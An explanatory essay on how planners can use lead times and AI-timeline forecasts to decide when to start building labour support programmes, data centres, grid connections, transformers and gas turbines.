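# Lead times for planning AI-driven changes in work and computing infrastructure when AI timelines are uncertain

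## What a lead time is and how it sets the latest date to start

Governments want support in place for workers whose jobs artificial intelligence (AI) changes. Companies want enough data centres (the buildings full of computers that run AI systems) by the time customers need them. Nobody knows when either need will become pressing, but planners can find out roughly how long the preparations take. The lead time is the time from the decision to prepare until the preparations work.

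Lead times can differ widely within a single project. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that contractors typically finish a large data centre in one to two years, with the very largest sites taking somewhat longer. Planning, permitting and completing new grid infrastructure takes 5 to 15 years, according to the International Energy Agency's *Electricity 2026* (2026). Not every data centre needs new lines, but the wait for a grid connection alone can be longer than construction. In Europe the average wait for large data centres has reached 6.1 years, according to TechRadar's *European data center builders could be waiting six years to get connected*, though that figure comes from AVK, which sells power equipment.

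In 2019, the developer Digital Realty applied to build a data centre in Santa Clara, California. *Data centers in Nvidia's hometown stand empty awaiting power* (Gittelsohn and Ma, 2025) reports that about six years later the four-floor building was a vacant shell without its full power supply. The city's utility was carrying out a $450 million upgrade to serve this and other customers, due for completion in 2028. Digital Realty hoped to get its electricity sooner, but if it has to wait for the upgrade, the project will have taken nine years from application to full power. A company spokesman thought three years was closer to normal in most of the US.

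The slowest necessary part fixes the lead time of the whole, so a finished building is no evidence that a data centre is ready.

### The dates a planner works with

The start and end points of a lead time are partly a matter of convention. Epoch AI's analysts count from the planning of a new AI model until the company deploys it, and they concede that this measure is vague for chip factories. For a factory, they count from when investors credibly signal that they will pay to some point between the first chips, many of which may be faulty, and full production. A stricter end point is better for planning. A data centre is ready when it has chips and power, and an unemployment benefit is ready when it pays out, not when the law creating it passes.

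The arrival date is when the change being planned for begins, such as the month in which a region's demand for computing outgrows its capacity, or the quarter in which employers start to cut a certain kind of office job. Because this date is unknown, the planner works with an arrival distribution, a set of probabilities such as 10% by the end of 2029, based partly on forecasts of AI progress. The readiness date is when a preparation is complete and usable. The latest start date is the planner's chosen readiness date minus the lead time. A utility that wants a new substation working by the end of 2032, and needs four years to get it, has to commit by the end of 2028.

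The word "chosen" matters. Nature does not hand the planner a readiness date. Picking one means accepting some chance that the change comes first.

Compute means the chips and computing capacity that companies use to train and run AI systems. Because these chips use a lot of electricity, the industry usually states the size of its largest sites in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. According to *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026), one gigawatt can power 750,000 US homes.

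### When it is safe to wait for a signal

Waiting has an obvious appeal. Evidence improves with time, and money that nobody has yet committed can go elsewhere. But a planner who waits for a signal still has to decide what to do about it and then do it. The warning time, meaning the time between the first usable signal of a change and its arrival, must be long enough for both:

**warning time ≥ time to decide + time to build**

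A preparation's lead time is the time it takes to build, counted from the decision. If the lead time is four years and a council or company board needs one year to decide, the first usable signal has to come at least five years before the change begins. If it comes only two years before, the preparation will be ready three years after the change has begun. When the signal would come too late, the planner must either start before the evidence is in, shorten the lead time or the decision, or find an earlier signal.

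A lead time can sometimes be shortened. A board can settle in advance what it will do if a given signal appears, which cuts the time to decide to almost nothing. A developer can also shorten the build by working around its slowest part. *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the AI infrastructure firm Crusoe did this at its campus in Abilene, Texas, where it built a 300-megawatt (0.3-gigawatt) gas plant to supplement limited utility power while it waits for more grid capacity. The remaining option is to look for an earlier signal, but this often doesn't help because early signals tend to be poor.

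In Texas, for example, companies that want to connect large new loads, most of them data centres, to the state's main grid must apply to its operator years before the demand arrives. The queue of applications grew from about 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW by January 2026, in a system whose record peak demand is 85 GW. Only a limited and uncertain share of these projects may ever go ahead, according to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). A utility that treated the queue as a forecast would build far too much, but the queue is still its earliest evidence of new demand. The definition of warning time requires a signal to be both early and usable, and the raw queue is early but barely usable.

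For labour, the more common problem is that the signal comes late. Statistics show a change only after it has begun, and the detection lag is the time between the start of the change and its appearance in the planner's data. A planner whose only evidence is the change itself therefore has a negative warning time. With a detection lag of six months, a year to decide and four years to build, help reaches workers five and a half years after they started to need it.

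According to *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), AI's effects on jobs are invisible in aggregate statistics but concentrated in particular occupations and regions, where they show up in layoff filings and job advertisements. The paper cites the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, in support. If so, a ministry that watches the national unemployment rate has a longer detection lag than one that reads local filings. Even the filings give little warning, because US federal law requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and a training programme takes longer than that to set up. As an earlier signal, the paper proposes its own scores of how exposed each occupation is to AI, which put 84 of 236 occupations in the San Francisco Bay Area past a moderate-risk threshold by 2026. Using these scores would lengthen the warning time, but they measure what AI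 could take over, and employers may take years to act on that or never do so.

The waiting condition also explains a disagreement about labour policy that is about how long the warning time will be, though it can look like a disagreement about AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) accept that governments can activate support when they observe effects such as displacement or falling wages. They add that this assumes disruption unfolding over years. If AI rapidly automated a broad range of office and professional work, the assumption would fail, and retraining might not help much either, since comparable new jobs might not appear in time. A forecast of what AI will be able to do doesn't show how long the warning time will be.

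Funding more generous unemployment insurance, adding places on retraining courses and creating benefits that move with a worker from job to job all take years of legislative and administrative work. Switching on an existing programme might take weeks. A government may therefore be able to wait for evidence before activating support, but not before creating it. A plan to "respond to the data" is sound only if the necessary programmes already exist.

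### The chance of being late

Once the planner has an arrival distribution, the risk in a given start date follows directly. If work starts today, the preparation is ready at today plus the lead time. It is late if the change arrives before then. So:

**chance of being late = probability that the arrival date falls before today + lead time**

Suppose the lead time is four years and today is the end of 2026. In this invented example, the planner gives the change a 2% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 5% by the end of 2028, and 10% by the end of 2029. The chance then rises ten points a year to 40% by the end of 2032. The remaining 60% is the chance that the change arrives later or never.

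| Work starts at the end of | Ready at the end of | Chance that the change comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2029 | 10% |
| 2026 (today) | 2030 | 20% |
| 2027 | 2031 | 30% |
| 2028 | 2032 | 40% |

Starting today leaves a 20% chance of being late, and the planner can't reduce it by changing the start date. A planner who will accept at most a 10% chance must be ready by the end of 2029, so the latest start date was the end of 2025, a year ago. Long lead times often put planners in this position. Starting now can still help, but the planner has to shorten the work, prepare part of it sooner or accept the higher risk.

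Planners can also use this arithmetic to check whether a change is really too far off to act on. In the example, the change is more likely than not to come after 2032 or not at all. A planner who treats this as "not before 2033" and starts work in 2029 accepts a 40% chance of being late, perhaps without noticing.

A planner learns little from a year in which the change doesn't come. If the planner puts off the start until the end of 2027 and the change hasn't come by then, the 2% of cases in which it came that year drop out. That leaves 28 points out of 98, or about a 29% chance of being late. The uneventful year lowers that chance by about one point, while the delay raised it by ten. The real argument for waiting is that better evidence could shift the whole distribution during that year.

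A lead time that slips has the same effect as a late start. If four years turn into five, the 20% in the table becomes 30%, even if the planner did everything on schedule. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Osmonbekov that she expects 50 to 60% of data centre projects to miss the one-to-two-year window their developers hope for. Time spent deciding also delays the start, so the row for 2027 applies to a government that wants to "start today" but faces a year of consultation.

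The rule doesn't account for how late the preparation will be or how much harm the delay will do. Being a month late may hardly matter, but being four years late may defeat the purpose of preparing. The acceptable chance of being late therefore depends on how that harm compares with the drawbacks of starting earlier.

### Who plans, and what a mistake costs

Several kinds of planner face this choice. National governments legislate benefits, fund training and set the rules for building power lines. Regional governments grant land and permits, and often run the colleges where people retrain. Utilities build the substations and lines. AI firms and data centre developers commit to chips and buildings, and employers decide whom to hire and retrain. These planners depend on one another's dates. When a developer's data centre in Santa Clara is ready depends on when the city utility starts work,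 and a laid-off worker's course may depend on whether a parliament passed a budget three years earlier.

Preparing too early leaves facilities idle and programmes unused. An advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt including its computing equipment, by the IEA's figures, or $40 to 50 billion for a gigawatt. Developers can limit the loss by building only the shell. Digital Realty spends 20 to 25% of the final construction cost on a shell, and its finished US centres average $13.3 million per megawatt. On those averages, an empty 48-megawatt building like the one in Santa Clara ties up roughly $130 to 160 million. Utilities may invest in generation and lines for a customer who never connects, so they have begun to ask developers for more money up front. The mismatch between fast data centre construction and slow energy investment may also raise electricity prices for other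 users in some places.

An unused labour programme wastes less construction, but it still takes up staff, course places and political attention that could have gone to people in need today. How much it takes up depends on how much of the programme a government builds in advance. For Britain, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a review of the country's approach to regulating AI, recommends having the infrastructure to scale up assistance quickly, suggesting this could be a low-risk, high-reward option. That seems right for payment systems and eligibility rules, which are also useful in an ordinary recession. It is less obvious for training in particular skills, which can turn out to be the wrong ones.

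Preparing too late leaves demand unserved and workers unsupported. Grid constraints could delay around 20% of the data centre capacity that companies plan to build worldwide by 2030, according to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025). Blackouts are less likely than delays because utilities generally refuse new customers they cannot serve reliably. Developers instead wait for years or accept a connection that the utility may interrupt when the grid is under strain. For workers, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that earlier waves of automation caused significant hardship while people moved between jobs, even where many of them later saw strong wage gains. Support works better before displacement than after a layoff notice, according to *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, although its data measure occupations' exposure, not programme results.

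Sarma and colleagues explain why being late can seem worse than preparing too much, and why it isn't always. The harm from preparing too little is vivid, and people can trace it to whoever failed to act. The costs of preparing too much, such as projects that never found funding, are diffuse and slow to appear, so planners tend to underrate them. Taken far enough, the argument that being late is worse would justify almost any precautionary spending.

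How early to start depends largely on who pays for being early. The Digital Realty spokesman told Gittelsohn and Ma, "You don't want to be late." That was sound business for a developer in 2025, because tenants had already committed to 74.3% of the data centre capacity under construction in the US, often years before completion. A utility that builds a line for a tenant who has not signed a commitment lacks that protection, and its other customers may have to pay for the line.

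## Estimating when AI could change work and the demand for compute

Published dates for advanced AI range from next year to the end of the century, but few are for the events planners need to anticipate. A ministry wants to know when layoffs of office workers will exceed the support it can provide, and a utility wants to know when demand for computing will exceed the capacity of its substations. Planners have to decide what they need a date for before using a published one.

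### Choosing the event

Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most economically valuable work. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that such forecasts often treat as one. The first is capability, when some system can do the work, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when companies build the capability into widely used products and ways of working. The third is societal transformation, when the effects can be measured on a large scale, for instance in productivity or employment. Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the third, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

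Labour programmes have to be ready for the third stage, but computing capacity has to be ready for the second. Some of that capacity is needed before the first stage, because companies need chips to train a system. The date AGI is expected is therefore too late a deadline for data centre developers, and may be earlier than labour ministries need.

The event also needs to be defined precisely enough that planners can tell whether it has happened. "AI transforms office work" is too vague. "More office workers lose their jobs to AI in a year than our programmes can take on" is better, since a ministry can count its course places and caseworkers. For compute, the definition should include an amount, such as customers in a region wanting 500 megawatts more than its grid can supply.

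### The forecasts and the questions behind them

The longest-running survey of AI researchers is by AI Impacts, a research group that has repeated it since 2016. In the 2023 round, which Katja Grace and colleagues wrote up, the group asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Half of the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this, while the rest gave its probability 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. The analysts fitted a smooth curve to each of 1,714 answers, and the average of the curves reached 50% in 2047. On a separate question about full automation of labour, meaning every occupation, the 50% date was 2116.

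Much of the 69-year gap between those dates may come from how people respond to "tasks" and "occupations", rather than from the time that adoption takes. Sarma and colleagues say that the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability, but AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* describes both questions as being about feasibility. If that is right, a planner can't use the gap to measure adoption. The same analysis pools the two questions and estimates that the median expert thinks full automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103.

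Those figures are out of date. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The two medians moved to 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About 10% of the 19,874 researchers invited replied, and the analysis used 1,580 answers. AI Impacts thinks the survey underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, who publish less and less at the conferences it samples from.

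Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel a more demanding question, which was when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065, and the median superforecaster said 2047.

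All of those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which both groups gave an 80% chance. Multiplying by that 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The definition also suits a labour ministry poorly. A system could meet it while costing five times as much as the staff it would replace, which would give employers little reason to use it. AI could also replace call-centre staff long before it outperforms the best lawyers.

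People closer to the technology, or betting on it, give earlier dates. The median on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although its definition of AGI is easier to meet than most. According to Sarma and colleagues, some leaders of the top laboratories expect AGI within one to four years. Answers depend heavily on wording. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers in which 22% said that AGI already exists, while 52% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

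The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how much a single group's dates can move. In December 2025 the group, known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, revised its model to include power shortages, data centre delays and limits on chip supply, and its dates moved back by about four years. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (Isshiki, 2026) gives the new central dates as May 2031 for an "automated coder" and July 2034 for superintelligence. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

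Forecasts then moved earlier again. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his personal median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). By August, his median was November 2027 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

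The November change came mainly from an estimate by METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it historically had, mostly because of AI itself. Three months earlier, the most aggressive AI Futures forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up that large by November. Others who saw the same evidence changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of the automated research staff in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns equally against plans that need more time than that and plans that fail if the change comes later.

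This group's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so a planner who thinks governments might impose a pause should shift some probability to later dates. Because METR's measurements drove many of these revisions, the forecasts that moved together in November 2026 aren't several independent pieces of evidence.

The 10% and 90% dates in the August forecasts are more useful to a planner than the medians. The three forecasters share a model and much of the same data, but their medians for the automated coder ran from November 2027 to January 2030. Their 10% dates all fell in the first half of 2027, while their 90% dates ran from 2030 to 2070.

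### How the forecasts have fared

The writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI predictions with what happened and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. Todd himself had forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

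The survey that gives the 2042 date looks far off on one of its nearer-term questions. Its median respondent expected AI to first solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous in mathematics, around 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If so, the 28-year error wouldn't discredit every answer in the survey, but it would be a good reason not to plan around its median.

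Todd judges that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, since what they said would take six months took between six and 18. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the tracker AI Forecast Ledger, shows that only one of the five prominent predictions it had settled by September 2026 had come true. The misses included predictions by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would write 90% of code and by Sam Altman of OpenAI that agents would join the workforce in 2025. This result is closer to Todd's than it seems, because the tracker counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss, and it selects the most prominent claims. For someone planning a four-year project, how late a prediction came true matters more than whether it met its deadline.

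Economic forecasts need a different correction. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Use of AI at work ran somewhat ahead of expectations, reaching 5.7% of tasks by the end of 2025 against a typical forecast of 4%. Revenue also grew faster than superforecasters expected. They forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies looks too high, so planners can overcorrect even for revenue.

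Based on this record, a planner should move older capability forecasts earlier, leave forecasts of job losses roughly where they are, and multiply the time frames company leaders give by up to three, so that "one to four years" becomes one to twelve years. The multiplier is a rough guide at best, because Todd tested it on short-range claims during a single period of fast progress.

The planner should also avoid correcting forecasts for errors that the forecasters have already fixed. Todd had fixed the main errors in his method by the end of 2025, and the AI Futures group revised its dates only weeks ago. The December 2024 survey needs a large correction, but the November 2026 forecasts may need none, or one in the other direction.

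### Capable AI and slow employers

The strongest objection to a labour ministry planning around the earliest credible capability forecast is that organisations change slowly, whatever the technology can do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. The standard precedent is electricity. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted it.

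In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* (November 2026), the commentator Hanania granted that those who predicted rapid improvement in AI "have clearly been correct", but asked where the economic growth and job losses were. Surveys of AI use give his doubts some support. In a PwC survey cited in Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed*, only 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used AI agents.

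Radiology shows how a forecast about jobs can fail even when the technology improves. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes him calling that "way early" and giving two reasons. Cheaper readings led hospitals to order more scans, so demand for radiologists held up. He had also assumed that all radiologists worked like a former student of his who only interpreted scans. Outsiders can easily repeat both mistakes with any office job they know by its most visible task.

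Even fast AI progress need not cause a sudden crisis. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. According to Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the respondents included 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, and 38 superforecasters. In that scenario, the experts expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of the fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. Spread evenly, that is roughly 400,000 jobs a year. Existing programmes might cope with that, although actual losses would cluster in certain places and occupations.

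There are good reasons to doubt that electricity is the right comparison. Factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, while AI reaches any office with an internet connection. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that people have adopted AI faster than they did the personal computer, though very unevenly between countries. The calm in the job market so far is also weaker evidence than Hanania suggests. METR first found a model that could reliably finish three-hour software tasks in the spring of 2026, so employers have had little time to reorganise around such systems. Current job-market data can show that displacement hasn't started on a large scale, but not how fast it would go once it did.

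Evidence on how AI capability spreads suggests that change will be gradual and start soon. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's work on over 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. They found broad, steady improvement and little sign of sudden jumps in particular kinds of work. If the trend holds, AI will do most such tasks to a minimally acceptable standard 88 to 97% of the time by 2030. A steady rise would give planners more warning than a jump. But the researchers measured separate tasks, and employers can rarely cut a job just because AI does most of its tasks passably.

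Slow adoption gives compute planners less extra time than it gives labour planners. Companies buy chips to train new systems before they have customers for them, and revenue has been beating forecasts while employment has barely moved. AI will therefore probably change the demand for compute before it changes work, so a utility should expect an earlier date than a labour ministry. Revenue may still lag behind capability, a risk Amodei considers when deciding how much compute to buy. The two forecasts are also linked, because late delivery of power and chips, which the December 2025 AI Futures model allowed for, would slow AI progress and give the labour ministry more time.

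### An illustrative distribution

Suppose a ministry wants to estimate when AI could displace office workers faster than existing programmes can handle. It can build an arrival distribution by writing down a few interpretations of the evidence, assigning dates to each, and weighting them.

In the fast reading, AI that can do nearly all office work exists by about 2028, which the AI Futures group thinks may well happen, and employers adopt it within a few years. In the middle reading, AI reaches that capability in the early 2030s, near the Metaculus date, and strains the programmes a few years later. The slow reading suits someone who expects adoption to take decades, and it is close to the Forecasting Research Institute panel's dates after multiplying in the 80%.

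In the table's fourth row, the ministry weights the fast reading at 25%, the middle one at 50% and the slow one at 25%. The chance by the end of 2031, for example, is 0.25 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% + 0.25 × 0% = 25%.

| Reading or reader | By end of 2029 | By end of 2031 | By end of 2036 | By end of 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast reading | 30% | 60% | 90% | 95% |
| Middle reading | 5% | 20% | 50% | 85% |
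| Slow reading | 0% | 0% | 10% | 35% |
| **Illustrative distribution (25/50/25)** | **10%** | **25%** | **50%** | **75%** |
| Reader who leans fast (50/40/10) | 17% | 38% | 66% | 85% |
| Reader who leans slow (10/40/50) | 5% | 14% | 34% | 61% |

This distribution is an example, not a forecast. The weights and most of the dates are judgements, and the remaining 25% covers the event coming after 2046 or never. Someone who trusts METR's estimate of the speed-up would put more weight on earlier dates, while someone who finds the radiology example persuasive, or expects governments to slow AI development, would put more on later ones. A country with thin unemployment insurance and few training places should use earlier dates throughout, because a smaller wave of layoffs would overwhelm its programmes.

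If the probability is spread evenly between the dates in the table, the reader who leans fast reaches 10% in late 2028 and the one who leans slow in early 2031, little more than two years apart. They reach 50% in early 2034 and late 2042, nearly nine years apart. Like the three AI Futures authors, they disagree mostly about the later dates. A planner who will accept only a small chance of being late can therefore set a readiness date without first resolving the disagreement about the median.

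## How long computing infrastructure takes to build

Planners need to know lead times to work out when to start a project that must be ready by a given date. For computing infrastructure, lead times run from about six months for an order of chips to ten years or more for a long power line, and the parts a developer controls tend to be quicker. These figures can also go out of date quickly. In 2021 a buyer waited about two years for a gas turbine, and an American buyer now waits about six.

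### Chips, buildings and chip plants

Epoch AI has matched lead times to how much an AI company has invested in compute. A company with modest needs can rent chips within days. As it grows, it has to buy chips, then build data centers for them, and eventually rely on chipmakers to expand their plants.

| What has to happen | Company's investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
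| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | About $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 to 30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip plant | About $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip plant | About $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

By this estimate each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year, which Epoch AI expects to slow investment down.

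The six-month figure for chips is based on old purchases. Meta waited that long for 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and analysts reported waits of tens of weeks for the A100's successor, the H100. Nvidia has since replaced both. The figure also assumes that chipmakers have spare capacity. When orders exceed what their plants can make, buyers also have to wait for chipmakers to add capacity.

Upgrading an existing chip plant takes about two years. ASML, the Dutch company that supplies most of the equipment, needs 12 to 18 months to deliver it, and the chipmaker then has to install the machines and adjust them until most of the chips work. Building a new plant takes four to five years. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC expected construction in Arizona to take about three years, not counting permits and preparation. US federal environmental reviews averaged about 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018, although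 Epoch AI expects them to delay chip plants less under the current government.

Data centre developers can't expand chip production themselves, so a region that expects to need far more compute in 2031 depends on decisions that TSMC and its rivals make around now.

Construction times for buildings are more predictable. Contractors need 18 to 24 months to build the shell in most US markets, according to *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026). Estimates vary more for the largest campuses. Epoch AI's table gives two to three years, but its discussion gives one to three, on the grounds that developers can put up several buildings at once. Among its examples, Crusoe aimed to bring its Abilene campus to 1.2 GW two years after construction began, while Meta's Hyperion campus, at more than 1.5 GW, looked likely to take four to five years, longer than either range.

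### What satellite images add

Developers' announcements are a poor guide to these dates, so Epoch AI also tracks the largest American sites through satellite images and building permits. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) covers 13 of these sites and gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW. The shortest time is for xAI's Colossus 2, which the company projected would take 12 months.

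Much of that range was still a forecast, so it is better evidence of what builders were attempting than of what they usually achieve. When Epoch AI published it in November 2025, it expected five campuses to pass 1 GW during 2026, and none of the five had done so yet. At Abilene, images from late September 2025 suggested that two buildings were fully working, and Epoch AI forecast that the campus would reach the full gigawatt in July 2026.

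Opening dates can also mislead, because these campuses open in phases. Epoch AI forecast that the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site would start up in March 2026 and the last in September 2027. It expected Hyperion's first phase to start up in January 2028 and found no clear completion date for the whole site. A planner who needs a gigawatt should ask when the full gigawatt will be running.

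The measurements are accurate to within months at best. Epoch AI counts construction as starting when land clearing becomes visible or a permit shows that work has begun. It assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, unless power or cooling equipment is still missing. It estimates a site's power from the size of its cooling equipment, which could be off by a factor of two, though the error was at most a factor of 1.5 in the cases it could check.

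The starting point of these measurements matters most for planning, because satellite images don't show a developer looking for land or waiting for a utility to reply. A campus that went from bare ground to 1 GW in two years may have spent several more years applying for power, so comparing the 3.6 years above with a seven-year grid wait doesn't show that construction is the quicker route.

### The wait for the grid

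Power plants need permission to feed electricity into the grid, and large users such as data centres need permission to draw from it. These are separate applications with separate queues, and journalists often confuse the two.

For US power plants, the usual figure is about five years from requesting a grid connection to operating commercially. That was the median for plants that came online in 2025, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research cited by Osmonbekov. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) gives a 2025 median of 5.5 years, which fell to 4.8 for plants completed in the first half of 2026. Times vary widely by region. In PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern states and the District of Columbia, the average passed eight years in 2025, according to an analysis by the research organisation RMI that Quartz reports. Texas connects its plants about two years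 faster than the rest of the country, according to the Senate Energy Committee.

These figures cover only the plants that were built. Of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2019, 13% was operating by the end of 2024, and developers had withdrawn 77%. The figures also reflect past conditions, since a plant that opened this year after the median wait would have applied in about 2021, before most of the data centre boom. Recent reforms may have shortened the wait for new applicants. S&P Global's *US Interconnection Queues See Natural Gas Surge* (2026) reports that over 22% of the capacity in the queue now has an approved connection agreement, and that this share is rising.

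Large users in the US wait an average of four years for a grid connection, according to a 2026 outlook from the property firm JLL that Lovely cites. In 2022 the wait was 12 to 18 months. It is measured from the developer's first request until the utility can deliver the contracted power, and includes the utility's studies, equipment orders, construction of lines and substations, and regulators' approvals. In Texas, the queue of large users grew from more than 230 GW in January to about 410 GW by April 2026. The 6.1-year European average is also for large users.

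The most quoted wait for a large grid connection is seven years, in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market. Lovely gives this as the average for a 100-megawatt connection. The figure seems to come from a letter that the local utility, Dominion Energy, sent in August 2024. Dominion expected the wait, which had usually been three to four years (Axios, 2024), to grow by one to three years, to "as long as seven years" (Bloomberg, 2024). This applied only to data centres that needed more than 100 megawatts and that Dominion had not already evaluated.

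Seven years was therefore a maximum in 2024. Later reports may have mistaken it for an average, though the real average may also have risen. WTVR's *Data center demand surges* reports that by February 2026 Dominion had received requests for about 25 GW of large connections to be made by the end of 2031. Until Dominion commits to a date, a developer in its territory might plan on a wait of four to seven years.

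Lovely's article attributes delays to data centres partly to the 2,060 GW of capacity seeking connection at the end of 2025, but that is the queue of power plants and storage, which is easily confused with the queue of data centres. The two queues are linked, because a region short of electricity can't supply a new data centre until someone builds a plant. But a developer with a site in a region with spare generation has no reason to add the power plants' five-year wait to its own.

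### Transformers, turbines, lines and reactors

Large transformers change the voltage of electricity between the transmission lines and the site. In the second quarter of 2025, their lead time averaged 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, and transformers that connect power plants to the grid averaged 144 weeks, according to figures from the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie reported by Quartz. In May 2026, pv magazine reported that PwC analysts estimated lead times of up to four years for high-capacity units. A developer who has not yet reserved a unit should therefore allow for more than the average. Hitachi Energy plans to open a new US transformer plant in 2028, but Wood Mackenzie expects supply constraints to last well into the 2030s.

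Gas turbines take longer, with US deliveries averaging six years, according to Wood Mackenzie analyst Aurora Tenorio in Reuters' *AI power rush sends data centres hunting for used turbines* (November 2026). Wood Mackenzie's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* (2026) gave the same figure that spring, and most other mentions of it trace back to the firm. Tenorio also told Reuters that buyers and manufacturers are now discussing deliveries in 2030 and 2031, which is four to five years away and doesn't quite fit a six-year average.

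Other estimates are slightly lower. Bobby Noble of the Electric Power Research Institute, a US industry research body, says that large turbines take more than five years from order to delivery. The head of Mitsubishi Power's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa put the worldwide wait at five years in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), and said that order books were full through 2030. Middle Eastern buyers are competing with American data centres for turbines from the same factories. A planner could reasonably use five to six years.

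The wait for gas turbines might get shorter, though there is little sign of this yet. Wood Mackenzie forecast in February that lead times would start to fall by 2027 as new factories opened, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (2026). Reuters reports that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expect factories to have capacity to make about 87 GW of turbines in 2028, against demand for 129 GW. If they are right, the queue will still be growing then.

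These waits are also now longer than the two to three years Epoch AI estimated for a large power plant, which was at the low end of the two to six years that large American plants had historically taken to build. By 2025 a new combined-cycle gas plant, an efficient type that also uses the turbine's exhaust heat, took five years, up from three and a half in 2023, according to BloombergNEF data in Oil & Gas 360 (2026).

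A high-voltage transmission line in the US takes ten years or more to complete on average, according to a Californian transmission agency's estimate reported by Quartz. The Department of Energy finds that an interstate line typically needs more than four years, and sometimes up to 11, just to get all the permits required before construction can start. A planner who needs extra compute by the early 2030s should therefore look for sites that existing lines, or lines already under construction, can serve.

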